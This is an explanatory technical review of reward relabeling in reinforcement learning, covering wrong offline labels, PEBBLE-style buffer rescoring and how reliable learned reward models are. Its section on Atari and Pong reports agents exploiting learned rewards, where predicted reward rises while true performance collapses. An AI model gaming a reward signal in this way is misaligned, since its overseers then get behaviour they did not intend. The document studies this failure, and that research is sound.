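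Now suppose the dataset also shows the robot standing still, with a true reward of 0. Standing still also keeps the robot within the data. Under reversed rewards, standing still has a value of 0 and hopping −5, so the robot stands still. When the data contain several ways to survive, the labels determine which one the robot learns. This explains why wrong labels did more harm on the medium-replay datasets, which came from many different policies.

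### What the dataset has to contain

The paper proves that a pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem, which is to maximize return under the data's reward labels without ever taking a step that the data do not cover. Whether the learner does well with wrong labels therefore depends on which policies stay within the data.

For offline learning to succeed with wrong reward labels, the data must cover every step that the best policy would take. The data must also have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias, which means that among the policies that stay within the data indefinitely, those that score best by the wrong labels are nearly the best by the true reward. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough to keep its policy within the data. The proof ignores how hard it is in practice to find such a policy.

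Data from an optimal policy meet the condition with any labels, because the only way to stay within such data is to behave optimally. This fits ATAC's scores on the cheetah's expert data, which were all between 92 and 94. The condition can also hold for poor data if longer attempts are better, as they are when a fall ends the recording. Every cheetah attempt lasts 1,000 steps, so length does not separate better attempts from worse ones in the medium-expert data.

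People can create this kind of bias without intending to help the learner. In the Meta-World experiments, the researchers ended each successful attempt with a signal that the algorithms treat as staying at the goal forever, while the data for failed attempts stopped after 500 steps. Li and colleagues note that without this signal, every attempt would have the same length and the data would generally have no positive bias.

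### Giving unlabeled data a reward of zero

Wrong labels can also be deliberate. Yu and colleagues (2022) start with a small dataset with correct rewards and a large one without reward labels. They give every unlabeled transition the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero, and train on both datasets together. A reward model could relabel those transitions later, but the method does not need one.

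The zeros assigned to unlabeled records distort the rewards because the critic averages over all the records of a step. Suppose step A is worth 1 and has 10 labeled and 90 unlabeled records, while step B is worth 0.5 and has 10 labeled and 10 unlabeled records. Their average labels are 0.1 and 0.25, so the worse step looks better. If a tenth of the records were labeled for both steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.05, and the ranking would be correct.

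Yu and colleagues express the resulting loss as

label bias = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ (d_β(s, a) − d_π(s, a)) (1 − f(s, a)) r(s, a)

Here d_β is how often action a in state s appears in the combined data, d_π is how often the learned policy takes that action in that state, and f is the share of the matching records that have true labels. The sum covers all states and actions. The loss is large when the policy stops taking well-rewarded steps whose records are mostly unlabeled.

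The benefit is that more records reduce the errors caused by scarce data. In the worst-case bound, those errors again grow with 1/(1 − γ)², while label bias grows only with 1/(1 − γ), so added coverage can outweigh label bias in long tasks. The researchers tested this with CQL on the hopper, using 10,000 labeled transitions and a million unlabeled ones:

| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | All data, zeros added | All data, true rewards |
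|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |

Adding medium data to expert data lowered the score just as much with true rewards as with zeros, so the harm came from the added behaviour. Adding random data to medium data raised the score with true rewards but lowered it with zeros, which is a clearer example of harm from the labels. Zeros did less harm when there was more unlabeled expert data. With random labeled data and 10,000 unlabeled expert transitions, the score was 10.0 with zeros and 71.9 with true rewards. With a million expert transitions, the scores were 97.0 and 102.8.

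Selecting which data to add reduced the damage. When Yu and colleagues combined zero labels with Conservative Data Sharing, the score for medium plus random data rose from 9.9 to 33.2.

### When zeros beat learned rewards

Training with zero rewards often worked better than training with rewards from a model fitted to the labeled data. For a simulated four-legged robot in a medium-sized maze, zero rewards led to a score of 82.7, while learned rewards led to a score of 0. On the four door and drawer tasks, the average success rate was 56% with zero rewards and 41% with learned rewards.

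Yu and colleagues suggest that zeros can work better than learned rewards because the lowest possible reward can only underrate a step. A reward model overrates some steps, and the learner seeks those steps out. On the hopper, most of the difference disappeared with more labeled data. With 10,000 labeled expert transitions and a million medium ones, zeros scored 64.4 and learned rewards 51.7. With 20,000 labeled transitions, the scores were 99.2 and 96.7.

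Closing the door was a large exception among the door and drawer results. Policies trained with learned rewards succeeded in 99% of trials, compared with 12% for policies trained with zeros as the rewards for data from other tasks. The door had started closed in those data, so 99% of them already met the goal and almost every zero was wrong. The drawer had started closed too, and 92% of the shared data met the goal of closing it, yet policies trained with zeros succeeded in 99.6% of trials. Training on the labeled data alone gave 99.0%, so the drawer task was too easy to show whether the added labels were right.

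### Benchmarks that barely depend on the reward

A good score after relabeling does not show that the new rewards were accurate. The experiments with Conservative Data Sharing illustrate the problem. Here are the average success rates when Yu and colleagues repeated two of them with zeros in place of correct relabeled rewards:

| Tasks and sharing rule | Correct rewards | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Doors and drawers, all data | 59% | 56% |
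| Doors and drawers, selected data | 70% | 71% |
| Picking and placing, all data | 66% | 67% |
| Picking and placing, selected data | 75% | 75% |

These results are good evidence for selecting data, but they provide almost none that correct relabeling matters.

Li and colleagues propose measuring how far a dataset favours good behaviour whatever the labels. Let J\* be an estimate of the best possible return and J_w the lowest return from training on zero, random and reversed rewards. The measure is

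estimated positive bias = J\* / max(J\* − J_w, 0)

If J\* is a score of 100, ATAC's results give ratios of 100/8.5 ≈ 12 for the hopper's medium data and 100/59 ≈ 1.7 for the cheetah's medium-expert data. A high ratio means good performance on the dataset is weak evidence about the reward. The ratio depends on the algorithm, so a test of a relabeling method needs its own runs with wrong labels.

Some datasets do distinguish between better and worse labels. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Reward Labeling*, simulated human preferences between pairs of 20-step clips from D4RL. One method gave every step of the preferred clip a reward of +1 and every step of the other clip −1. Another fitted a reward model to the same preferences and used it to label the steps. Xu and colleagues compared both with training on the true rewards for the same transitions:

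| Dataset | True rewards | +1 and −1 labels | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 97.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 111.7 | 109.9 | 90.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 94.1 | 28.5 | 24.4 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 75.4 | 34.9 | 13.3 |

The binary labels are crude because, even when two clips are almost equally good, one gets the highest reward at every step and the other gets the lowest. The labels appear to work as well as true rewards on the medium-expert data, but they gave less than half the score of true rewards on the medium-replay data. A researcher who used only the medium-expert datasets would miss this weakness.

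Testing a relabeling method requires data in which the agent survives by behaving in several different ways, and comparisons with training on both zero rewards and true rewards. On the cheetah's medium-expert data, ATAC scored 46.4 with zero rewards and 91.5 with true rewards, so a relabeling method that reached 80 would have recovered about three quarters of the difference. On the hopper's medium data, ATAC scored higher with zero rewards than with true rewards, so even a score of 94 would not show that the new labels were right.

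### A new objective and the old behaviour

The reversed-reward experiment can also be read as a change of objective. If designers no longer wanted the hopper to run forward, they could reverse every stored reward and train a new agent. On the medium data, the agent trained on the old rewards scored 84.8 at running forward, and the agent trained on the reversed rewards scored 91.5, so relabeling made the behaviour worse by the new objective.

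That comparison probably overstates the danger. Li and colleagues tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each kind of label and kept the setting that scored best by the true reward. Designers who wanted the hopper to stop would choose the setting that scored best by the new objective, and might get a different result. Reversing the rewards did change the behaviour on the cheetah's medium-expert data, which included slower runs, and the score fell from 91.5 to 41.0.

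Old behaviour can persist even if the critic's values are correct for the new objective, just as the running data made the crouching walker lean forward too often. Suppose 99% of the records in some state show an old action and 1% show a new action that is better under the new objective. Under the same KL penalty, the new action must be worth ln 99 ≈ 4.6 points more before the policy chooses it half the time. If the data contain no example of the new action, this policy will never choose it, however the rewards are labelled.

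Training with all rewards set to zero can help to find out why an old behaviour persists. If the behaviour appears in that run too, a leftover reward for it cannot be the explanation. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning can also reproduce social biases in the data, such as racial or gender bias, and that relabeling may not easily correct them.

Changing which records the dataset contains may work better. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe transition from 16 datasets of simulated robots and trained ATAC on the rest, with no safety term in the reward. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on about half the tasks, roughly as often as the best specialised algorithm for each task. It failed on all four tasks in which the robot had to move in a circle.

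## What happens each time a learned reward model is updated?

The labels in those offline experiments were wrong, but they stayed the same throughout training. When an agent learns its reward from people's comparisons while learning to act, the labels keep changing. Each batch of comparisons produces a new version of the reward model, and every transition enters the buffer with a score from the version in use at the time. After 20 updates, the buffer may hold scores from 20 versions. Together, these scores can rank behaviour wrongly even if each version ranks it correctly.

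### How two correct versions produce a wrong ranking

Suppose a walking robot can take a careful step or a careless one, and both lead to the same place, so they differ only in reward. Version 1 of the reward model gives the careful step 1.0 and the careless step 0.8. Version 2 doubles those scores and subtracts 1.5, which gives 0.5 and 0.1.

Both versions score the careful step higher. The doubling only raises its predicted chance of winning a comparison of single steps, from 55% in version 1 to 60% in version 2. The subtraction changes no prediction, because comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point.

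The buffer holds 100 records of each step. The robot was clumsy at first, so most of the careless steps date from version 1 and most of the careful ones from version 2.

| | Version 1 score | Version 2 score | Records from versions 1 and 2 | Average stored reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful step | 1.0 | 0.5 | 10 and 90 | 0.55 |
| Careless step | 0.8 | 0.1 | 90 and 10 | 0.73 |

A critic that trains on these records learns to value the careless step more highly. Halving the version 1 scores without subtracting anything would also have reversed the ranking. If version 2 had instead added 0.5 to every score, the mixture would have exaggerated the careful step's lead.

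Rescoring all 200 records with either version 1 or version 2 restores the right order, because it puts every record on the same scale. This benefit does not depend on the new version being more accurate. Relabeling with the new version also applies what the model has learned from the latest comparisons.

### Learning only from fresh steps

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues avoided mixed scores by using on-policy learning. The current reward model scores the agent's latest steps, and the policy learns from them before training moves on to new ones. On-policy methods cope better with a changing reward, but the researchers still had to adjust one setting for the simulated robots, because the algorithm used there limits how far each update can move the policy. That limit can leave the agent exploring too little when the reward changes.

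They also rescaled the model's rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine the zero point. This works well for fresh data but could cause problems when the rewards are stored in a buffer. If the mean comes from recent behaviour, a careful step scores well above zero while the robot is clumsy, but close to zero once nearly all its steps are careful. Old careless steps could then keep higher scores than new careful ones, as in the table.

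### The PEBBLE cycle

PEBBLE keeps the old experience and rescores it. Lee and colleagues organise training as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without a task reward. It earns a bonus for reaching states far from those already in the buffer, so that the first clips show more than random twitching.
2. The algorithm selects pairs of clips and asks a teacher which is better. By default, it picks pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to even.
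3. It fits the reward model, an ensemble of three networks, to batches drawn from all the comparisons collected so far.
4. It rescores every transition in the buffer with the updated model. The first time, this also replaces the exploration bonuses.
5. The agent collects new steps, which the current model scores as they arrive. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, trains the critic and the policy (the "actor") on random batches from the buffer.

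The cycle then returns to step 2. On Quadruped-walk, a simulated four-legged walking task, a budget of 1,400 comparisons allowed 20 sessions of 70 comparisons each, with one session every 20,000 steps. Each clip in a comparison lasted 50 steps.

### How much rescoring contributed

Lee and colleagues tested the parts of the method on Quadruped-walk with 1,400 queries and ten runs. The method performed much better with rescoring than without it. Adding the exploration phase sped up learning further and raised final performance. The evidence is limited to learning curves for one task, and it doesn't show whether rescoring helped because the new scores were better or only because they were consistent, since no run rescored the whole buffer with an older version of the model.

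The researchers also compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their on-policy version of the 2017 method. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward with 1,400 queries, while Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100. On six robot arm tasks, PEBBLE again matched SAC and beat Preference PPO, though some of these tasks allowed up to 50,000 queries.

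Rescoring explains only part of PEBBLE's advantage in these comparisons, because PEBBLE also differs from Preference PPO in its exploration phase, its off-policy learner and how it chooses queries. Preference PPO improved on two of the three tasks when Lee and colleagues added the exploration phase to it. But exploration could only give Preference PPO a better starting policy, whereas PEBBLE could rescore the recorded steps and keep learning from them.

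The teacher in these experiments was a program that always answered correctly according to the true reward. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a later benchmark in which simulated teachers did make mistakes. PEBBLE and the 2017 method both performed well only when the answers contained no errors. Rescoring does not protect against a bad answer, because what the reward model learns from it can affect the score of every stored step.

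### Zeros that never change

Yu and colleagues had good offline results when they gave unlabeled data a permanent reward of zero. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, also start with zeros but later replace them. Their method collects 50,000 steps of random behaviour, labels each with zero, the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model to predict those labels before anyone gives feedback. The steps then go into the agent's buffer, where later versions of the model rescore them along with everything else. On a simulated two-legged walker with 100 comparisons, the method raised PEBBLE's final return from 174 to 490.

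In one ablation, Muslimani and Taylor kept the zero rewards on the random steps throughout training, and the walker performed worse. They suggest that the errors in these rewards persisted, whereas rescoring the steps could have reduced them over time.

This problem differs from the drifting zero point in the earlier example because the teacher in this ablation gave numerical ratings, which do set a zero point. The zero labels were also close to correct, since the researchers found that random behaviour mostly earns true rewards near zero. But the frozen records still made up about 70% of the buffer after the first 20,000 new steps. Because their labels were identical, the critic could not use them to distinguish slightly useful random movements from useless ones, which may have slowed learning. The evidence is again a learning curve for a single task.

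In a separate experiment, Muslimani and Taylor put the zero-labeled steps in the buffer without first training the reward model on them, then continued with PEBBLE. The average return was only 104, so the full method's gain did not come just from having extra data.

The method also failed on a running task when the researchers replaced the random behaviour with data from a fully trained agent and gave that data a reward of zero. It still rescored the stored data, but the reward model had learned from the wrong zeros, and rescoring can't remove an error that the model has already learned.

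### What an update leaves in place

Rescoring replaces the stored rewards. The old comparisons, the critic and the policy all carry over from before the update.

By the last of PEBBLE's 20 sessions on Quadruped-walk, 1,330 of the 1,400 comparisons come from earlier sessions. They remain useful if the teacher still wants the same thing. But suppose every comparison is between a fast walk and a quiet one, and the teacher prefers the fast walk in the first 19 sessions and the quiet walk in the last. The model that best fits all 1,400 answers scores the fast walk ln(1,330/70) ≈ 2.9 points higher than the quiet one. Rescoring the stored experience with this model would give every record a new score that still reflects the old preference.

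*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) changes the comparisons themselves. It turns each evaluator's numerical feedback into comparisons and fits a separate reward model for each person. These models then vote on pairs of attempts, and the method trains a shared reward model on the winning labels. This corrects for individual quirks, but it would not help if evaluators changed their minds after all the models had been trained.

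The critic also starts each new round with values learned from the old rewards. If an update lowers every reward by 0.5 in a task that never ends, and γ is 0.99, every correct value falls by 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. The best action stays the same, but the critic has to relearn all its values. Meanwhile, an action whose estimated value has already fallen can look worse than one whose estimate hasn't. PEBBLE limits such shifts by keeping the reward model's output between −1 and 1.

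PEBBLE's published procedure keeps the policy and buffer from the exploration phase but not the critic, so values learned from the exploration bonus do not carry over. Later reward model updates keep the existing critic. The policy changes only as the critic's estimates change, so it may keep collecting the old kind of behaviour for a while after every stored reward is up to date.

### Consistent scores from an unreliable teacher

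Recent systems have replaced the human teacher with a language model and kept PEBBLE's rescoring step. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to compare text descriptions of a simulated robot arm's movements. When GPT-4o-mini was simply substituted for PEBBLE's scripted teacher, it agreed with that teacher on only 58.2% of pairs, and the policy stayed poor throughout training. All the stored rewards came from the latest reward model, but that model had little reliable information to learn from.

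Many of the early pairs compared two failed attempts that were hard to tell apart. Tu and colleagues therefore asked the language model about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. This raised agreement to 64.8%. They also had the language model write an imagined attempt that was better than the preferred one, and added that comparison to the reward model's training data. Agreement then rose to 72.3%, partly because the improving policy produced clearer differences. On the tasks they tested, the full method did about as well as or better than a scripted teacher. The imagined attempts never entered the replay buffer, so they did not have to be physically possible.

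Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained a traffic-light controller for a simulated junction. GPT-4.1-nano compared short periods of traffic by how many cars got through and how much carbon dioxide they emitted. The system discarded the 44% of pairs for which its preference was uncertain. Every 5,000 steps, the system collected new comparisons, updated the reward model and rescored all the stored transitions.

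For the first 20,000 steps, the controller learned more slowly than controllers with fixed rewards. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the changing reward model was responsible. The critic may have had to catch up after each update, although the early reward model may also have been inaccurate. After 40,000 steps, the controller did better than ones trained on traffic flow or emissions alone. Its emissions were about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second, compared with about 60 for the best of nine hand-weighted combinations of the two objectives. Every run with the learned reward used full rescoring, so the results do not show how much rescoring helped.

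### When to rescore, and how much

The simplest schedule is to score all the stored experience once. *PrefMoE* (2026), an offline method, fits a reward model to a fixed set of human comparisons, uses it to label every transition, and only then trains the policy. All the scores come from one version of the reward model, but the method can't collect new comparisons based on the policy's new behaviour.

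Rescoring the whole buffer after each reward model update often takes less computation than one might expect. Over PEBBLE's 20 sessions on Quadruped-walk, the buffer grows to about 400,000 transitions, and rescoring it after every session takes about 4 million scorings. If the learner makes one update per step with batches of 1,024, it draws about 410 million transitions over the same period, so rescoring is a small part of the work even with three reward networks to run. Abdelkareem and colleagues criticise the computation that rescoring requires, which matters more with larger buffers, frequent updates or reward models that are slow to run. Doubling the number of sessions at the same spacing roughly quadruples the total number of scorings, because each later session has more transitions to rescore.

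Another option is to score transitions as the learner samples them. Every batch then uses the latest model, and training doesn't have to stop for a pass through the buffer. But in the PEBBLE example this would take 410 million scorings instead of 4 million, because the learner draws the same transitions repeatedly. The system could avoid most of the repetition by storing the reward model's version number with each score and rescoring a transition only when that number is out of date. This would never take more scorings than a full pass after each update, and would take far fewer if the learner sampled only a small part of the buffer between updates. Tu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both use the full pass.

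Rescoring only part of the buffer leaves some old scores mixed with new ones, but it can be enough. In the careful-step example, rescoring a random third of the version 1 records restores the correct ranking. Rescoring only the newest ten records of each step would change nothing, because version 2 already scored them. A system that can't rescore everything should therefore start with the oldest scores.

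*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) shows how a system can train while only part of its buffer has rewards. The reward for its simulated driver depends on a large vision-language model that is too slow to score each step as it happens. One process therefore stores new steps with an empty reward, a second fills in rewards for random batches in the background, and a third trains mainly on the steps that have rewards, starting once there are enough of them. The system does not revise existing rewards, but the same design could handle an updated reward model by marking them all as missing. The learner would then have fewer usable steps just after each update.

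A critic can learn from mixed labels if its inputs distinguish them. Shianifar and colleagues also keep original and relabeled records in one buffer, but their critic takes each record's preference weights as an input. PEBBLE's critic has no input for the reward model's version, so it averages the conflicting scores.

Designers can also start again with an empty buffer. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model repeatedly rewrites the reward function for a racing agent. The researchers trained agents on five of the final reward functions, with and without the buffer from the previous round. The old experience often helped early in training, but agents trained without it ended up driving in much the same way. The test compared keeping old experience with discarding it, so it does not isolate the effect of rescoring.

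## How reliable is a reward model on experience it was never trained on?

A reward model that works well for training one agent can fail to train another on the same task. When PEBBLE rescores its buffer, most of the new scores are extrapolated from a few comparisons. The scores may be inaccurate for the oldest behaviour if most of the comparisons came later.

Researchers can look for such errors with a relearning test. They freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and evaluate that policy using the true reward. If the new policy fails where the original one succeeded, training on the learned reward alone does not produce the intended behaviour.

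### Better runners, worse rewards

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues ran this test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They used HalfCheetah, a simulated cheetah that earns reward for running fast and loses a little for effort. Their method was close to PEBBLE without the exploration phase. A simulated teacher answered 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, and the algorithm rescored the replay buffer after each round.

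The researchers varied how long the agent trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round (1 million to 8 million in total), while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

With more training between rounds, the original agents ran better but the new agents ran worse. The likely reason is the mix of clips being compared. In the 8-million-step run that the researchers examined, most of the clips showed fast running, while those in the 1-million-step run covered slow and fast movement more evenly. Suppose the cheetah needs 800,000 steps to learn to run well, and each round compares clips of its current behaviour. It would then still be learning in 40 of the 50 rounds of the 1-million-step run, but in only five rounds of the 8-million-step run.

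McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model fitted fast running too closely and learned little about how bad movement becomes good. A new agent starts out moving badly, so it gets poor guidance when it most needs help. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment did not vary the mix of clips independently of training length.

On a small grid with a reward in one corner, longer training did not make the new policies worse. But the learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps, as measured by EPIC distance, which ignores scale and other differences that cannot change the best policy. A reward model can therefore become less accurate without producing worse policies in a relearning test.

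### A false reward in the other room

A second grid shows how a single error can ruin a new policy. A wall with a narrow doorway divides the grid into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original agent usually stayed inside, so the teacher had few clips of the outside room to compare. Those comparisons did little to constrain the reward model's predictions for the outside room, and some of those predictions were higher than any for the inside room.

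Here the researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each learned reward instead of training the new policies by trial and error. Such a policy will head for a false reward wherever it is. With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

Averaging the predictions of five networks removed these failures. Each network trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, and the algorithm put their outputs on a common scale before averaging. In the 20 runs, every new policy did at least as well as its original agent. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so their performance would not have revealed the problem with using one network.

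Suppose staying inside is worth 10 per step and an outside cell is worth −1, but the five networks predict 14, 3, −2, 6 and 4 for that cell. A policy that uses the first network's predictions will leave the room. The average prediction is 5, which is still wrong but is less than 10, so a policy that uses the average will stay inside. If the networks' errors were independent, averaging five of them would reduce the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but averaging would not help if all five made the same error.

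### Loopholes in Atari and endless rallies in Pong

The earlier tests used video games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games with expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it.

New agents trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing one, although a finished model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found behaviour that sharply increased the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. This is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while quality by the true objective falls.

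In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from simulated preferences matched the true reward fairly well when checked on the trained agent's own play. The new agent failed because it found other behaviour, which that check did not cover.

Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only after the feedback had stopped. While comparisons continued, clips of the agent exploiting a loophole soon reached the teacher, who could mark that behaviour as worse. The rewards also stayed current because the buffer did not store them, and the latest reward model scored each step when the learner sampled it. But keeping the rewards current did not make the reward model safe to use with a new agent.

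Christiano and colleagues tested the opposite case, applying a reward model trained on early behaviour to later behaviour, by making all the queries at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Their explanation is that the states an agent visits change as it learns, so early comparisons capture only part of the true reward. Early in training, a Pong agent loses most points, so its clips may show points being lost much more often than scored.

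Relabeling an old buffer usually means using a reward model trained on recent comparisons to score early behaviour. The HalfCheetah test is closer to this case than the Pong test, because an untrained cheetah moves much like the cheetah in the oldest records.

### From a new agent to an old buffer

A reward model that fails a relearning test may still rescore a buffer without ruining it. In the test, a new agent tries millions of actions and repeats those the model overrates. A buffer holds a fixed set of old steps, so rescoring it cannot add false rewards for positions that no agent ever reached.

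In the HalfCheetah experiment, the original agents learned from rescored buffers and performed best at the budget where new agents trained on the frozen rewards performed worst. The original agents also kept the policy and critic they had learned under earlier versions of the reward model. An agent that already runs well may rarely need accurate scores for flailing. McKinney and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the oldest records' scores, so the result shows only that any errors in those scores did not stop the original agents from improving.

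A reward error on old experience can still affect a skilled agent, because the critic spreads it to other states. Suppose a robot walks well, and its walking steps correctly earn 0.4 each. Its early records also include lying on its back, which should earn 0, but the reward model was never trained on comparisons of that position and predicts 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, walking forever has a value of 0.4/0.01 = 40, while lying down forever has an estimated value of 0.5/0.01 = 50. If lying down takes five unrewarded steps, its estimated value from a walking position is 0.99⁵ × 50 ≈ 47.5. The critic therefore assigns a higher value to lying down than to walking, even though every walking step is scored correctly.

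If the robot acts on this preference and feedback continues, the teacher will see clips of it lying down and can correct the model. The error may remain if the budget for comparisons has run out. It may also remain when a new agent is trained on the frozen reward, since the reward model gets no corrections during that training.

### How far a small reward error can grow

The largest possible effect of a reward error on a value is easy to calculate. Suppose the predicted reward r̂ differs from the true reward r by at most e at every step. For any fixed policy, the predicted and true values are discounted sums over the same steps. Their difference is therefore at most

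e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

A reward error of 0.1 per step can add up to a value error of 10 when γ is 0.99, or 1 when γ is 0.9. The agent can lose up to twice the value error by choosing the wrong policy. When γ is 0.99, for example, the estimated value may be 10 too low for the best policy and 10 too high for a worse one, so the agent could choose a policy whose true return is up to 20 below the best.

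These are worst cases, in which the errors all point the same way. Even then, an error that is the same at every step leaves the agent's choices unchanged in a task that never ends. If the errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, they mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the resulting value error is

0.1/√(1 − γ²) ≈ 0.7

A neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because the network gives similar scores to similar states. A robot that can stay in one overrated position gets nearly the same reward error at every step, which is close to the worst case.

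The bound also needs e to cover every step the policy might take, which low average error on the compared clips does not guarantee. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) derive a bound that applies the same factor to the average error over the states and actions the current policy visits, and adds a term for the critic's estimation error. Their bound supports making the reward model accurate on those states and actions, but it gives no guarantee about old records outside them.

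### Asking about current behaviour

Hu and colleagues argue that many feedback methods waste comparisons on behaviour that the agent no longer shows. PEBBLE can choose clips from anywhere in its buffer, often the pairs on which its reward networks disagree most. In a small navigation task with only eight comparisons, most of the clips chosen at random or by disagreement lay outside the area that the current policy visited. Choosing recent clips instead led to much better performance.

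The method, query-policy alignment (QPA), takes its clips from the agent's latest attempts, usually the last ten. It also cuts each compared pair of clips into pairs of shorter clips for extra training data. The table shows final returns averaged over five runs, with a scripted teacher.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
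| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |

The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 300 for both methods on the four-legged task, so the gain on that task is uncertain. On the walker and cheetah tasks, changing only the choice of clips also improved considerably on PEBBLE, so the gain did not depend on the other parts of QPA.

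The researchers then took 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole buffer and the rest from recent attempts. The agents learned less well on the locomotion tasks, presumably because fewer comparisons covered their current behavior. Keeping the last 50 attempts instead of ten also removed the benefit on a four-legged running task.

Old records get less supervision under this scheme, yet QPA still rescores all of them after every update. It limits their influence through hybrid replay, which draws half of each training batch from the whole buffer and half from the latest attempts. If the buffer holds 200,000 steps and 10,000 of them come from the latest attempts, the learner draws each recent step 21 times as often as each older one. Older steps still make up 47.5% of the batch, so the critic depends heavily on their labels.

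Performance was worse with no extra recent steps, and drawing 80% of the batch from recent attempts worked about as well as drawing 50%. Once the comparisons run out, QPA goes back to sampling the whole buffer evenly. In the example, the share of older steps would then rise to 95%, and the teacher could no longer correct their scores.

These results are compatible with those from HalfCheetah, because concentrating comparisons on current behaviour can help the agent in training and still produce a reward that trains a new agent poorly. Hu and colleagues measured the original agents' returns, which do not show how well the reward model scores old behaviour. Designers can reasonably favour recent clips if they will discard the reward model after training, but they need comparisons from a wider range of behaviour if they plan to use it to rescore an archive or train another agent.

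### Averaging, penalties and weights

A reward ensemble can be used to average its networks' scores or to choose comparisons on which the networks disagree. Averaging prevented failures in the two-room grid, although McKinney and colleagues did not test it on HalfCheetah. The evidence for choosing comparisons by disagreement is weaker. Christiano and colleagues found that it hurt performance on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing at random. Using disagreement also slowed the reward model's updates in Atari.

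Disagreement between the networks could also determine how much to lower a doubtful score. Suppose three networks predict 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for a recent step and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for an old one. Both averages are 0.5, but subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.42 for the recent step and 0.17 for the old one. This pessimism makes the critic less likely to learn a high value from a false reward, but it also penalises good behaviour that is rare in the comparisons. It doesn't help when the networks all predict the same wrong score.

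Giving uncertain records less weight in the critic's training sounds similar but can have no effect on the final value. The reward model gives the same score to every copy of the same step. If all those copies get a weight w, the critic's average reward for the step is

Σ w r̂ / Σ w = r̂

If a critic stores each value separately, giving a low weight to steps with poorly supported reward scores does not change the value it finally learns. The estimate only moves more slowly towards the wrong score. In a neural network, a low weight can help because better-supported steps then have more influence on the shared parameters. It can also reduce the influence of useful evidence, such as an old record that correctly shows where a bad action leads.

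### Comparing old behaviour with new

New comparisons of old clips can correct the scores directly, but the choice of pairs matters. Suppose a robot crawled in its early attempts and runs in its recent ones. The teacher has compared crawling clips only with each other and running clips only with each other. The true rewards are 0.2 per step for crawling and 0.8 for running. Adding 1 to the model's reward for every crawling step would not change its predictions for these pairs, but rescoring the buffer would then give crawling 1.2 per step and rank it above running.

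A single comparison between the two groups exposes the error. For clips of 50 steps, the faulty model gives crawling a total of 60 and running 40, so it predicts with near certainty that the teacher will choose crawling. When the teacher chooses running, the loss is about 20, compared with 0.69 for a fifty-fifty prediction. Training then lowers the crawling scores and raises the running scores. Comparing more crawling clips with each other would never have this effect. In practice, the robot may have passed through intermediate gaits that link the two groups, but the link is weak if few comparisons include those gaits.

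Ibarz and colleagues created some links of this kind without asking the teacher, by pairing early clips of the agent with clips from the expert demonstrations and automatically labeling the demonstrations as better. This added 1,000 comparisons to the initial 500. Performance improved in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but fell in Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor. A system could similarly label recent clips as better than early ones, but only if the agent has improved, which may not be true after a change of objective.

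Sorting held-out comparisons by age would show whether extra queries are needed. Christiano and colleagues set aside about 37% of the comparisons for each network to check how well it generalised, but a single average over such a set can hide poor performance on old behaviour. Suppose the model predicts 90% of recent comparisons correctly but only 55% of those involving early behaviour, which appears in 5% of the held-out set and makes up 30% of the replay buffer. Accuracy on the held-out set would be about 88%, but accuracy weighted by what the learner will sample would be about 80%. The check should include pairs that mix old and new clips, since pairs of the same age can miss the error in the crawling example.

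### Repairing a hand-written reward

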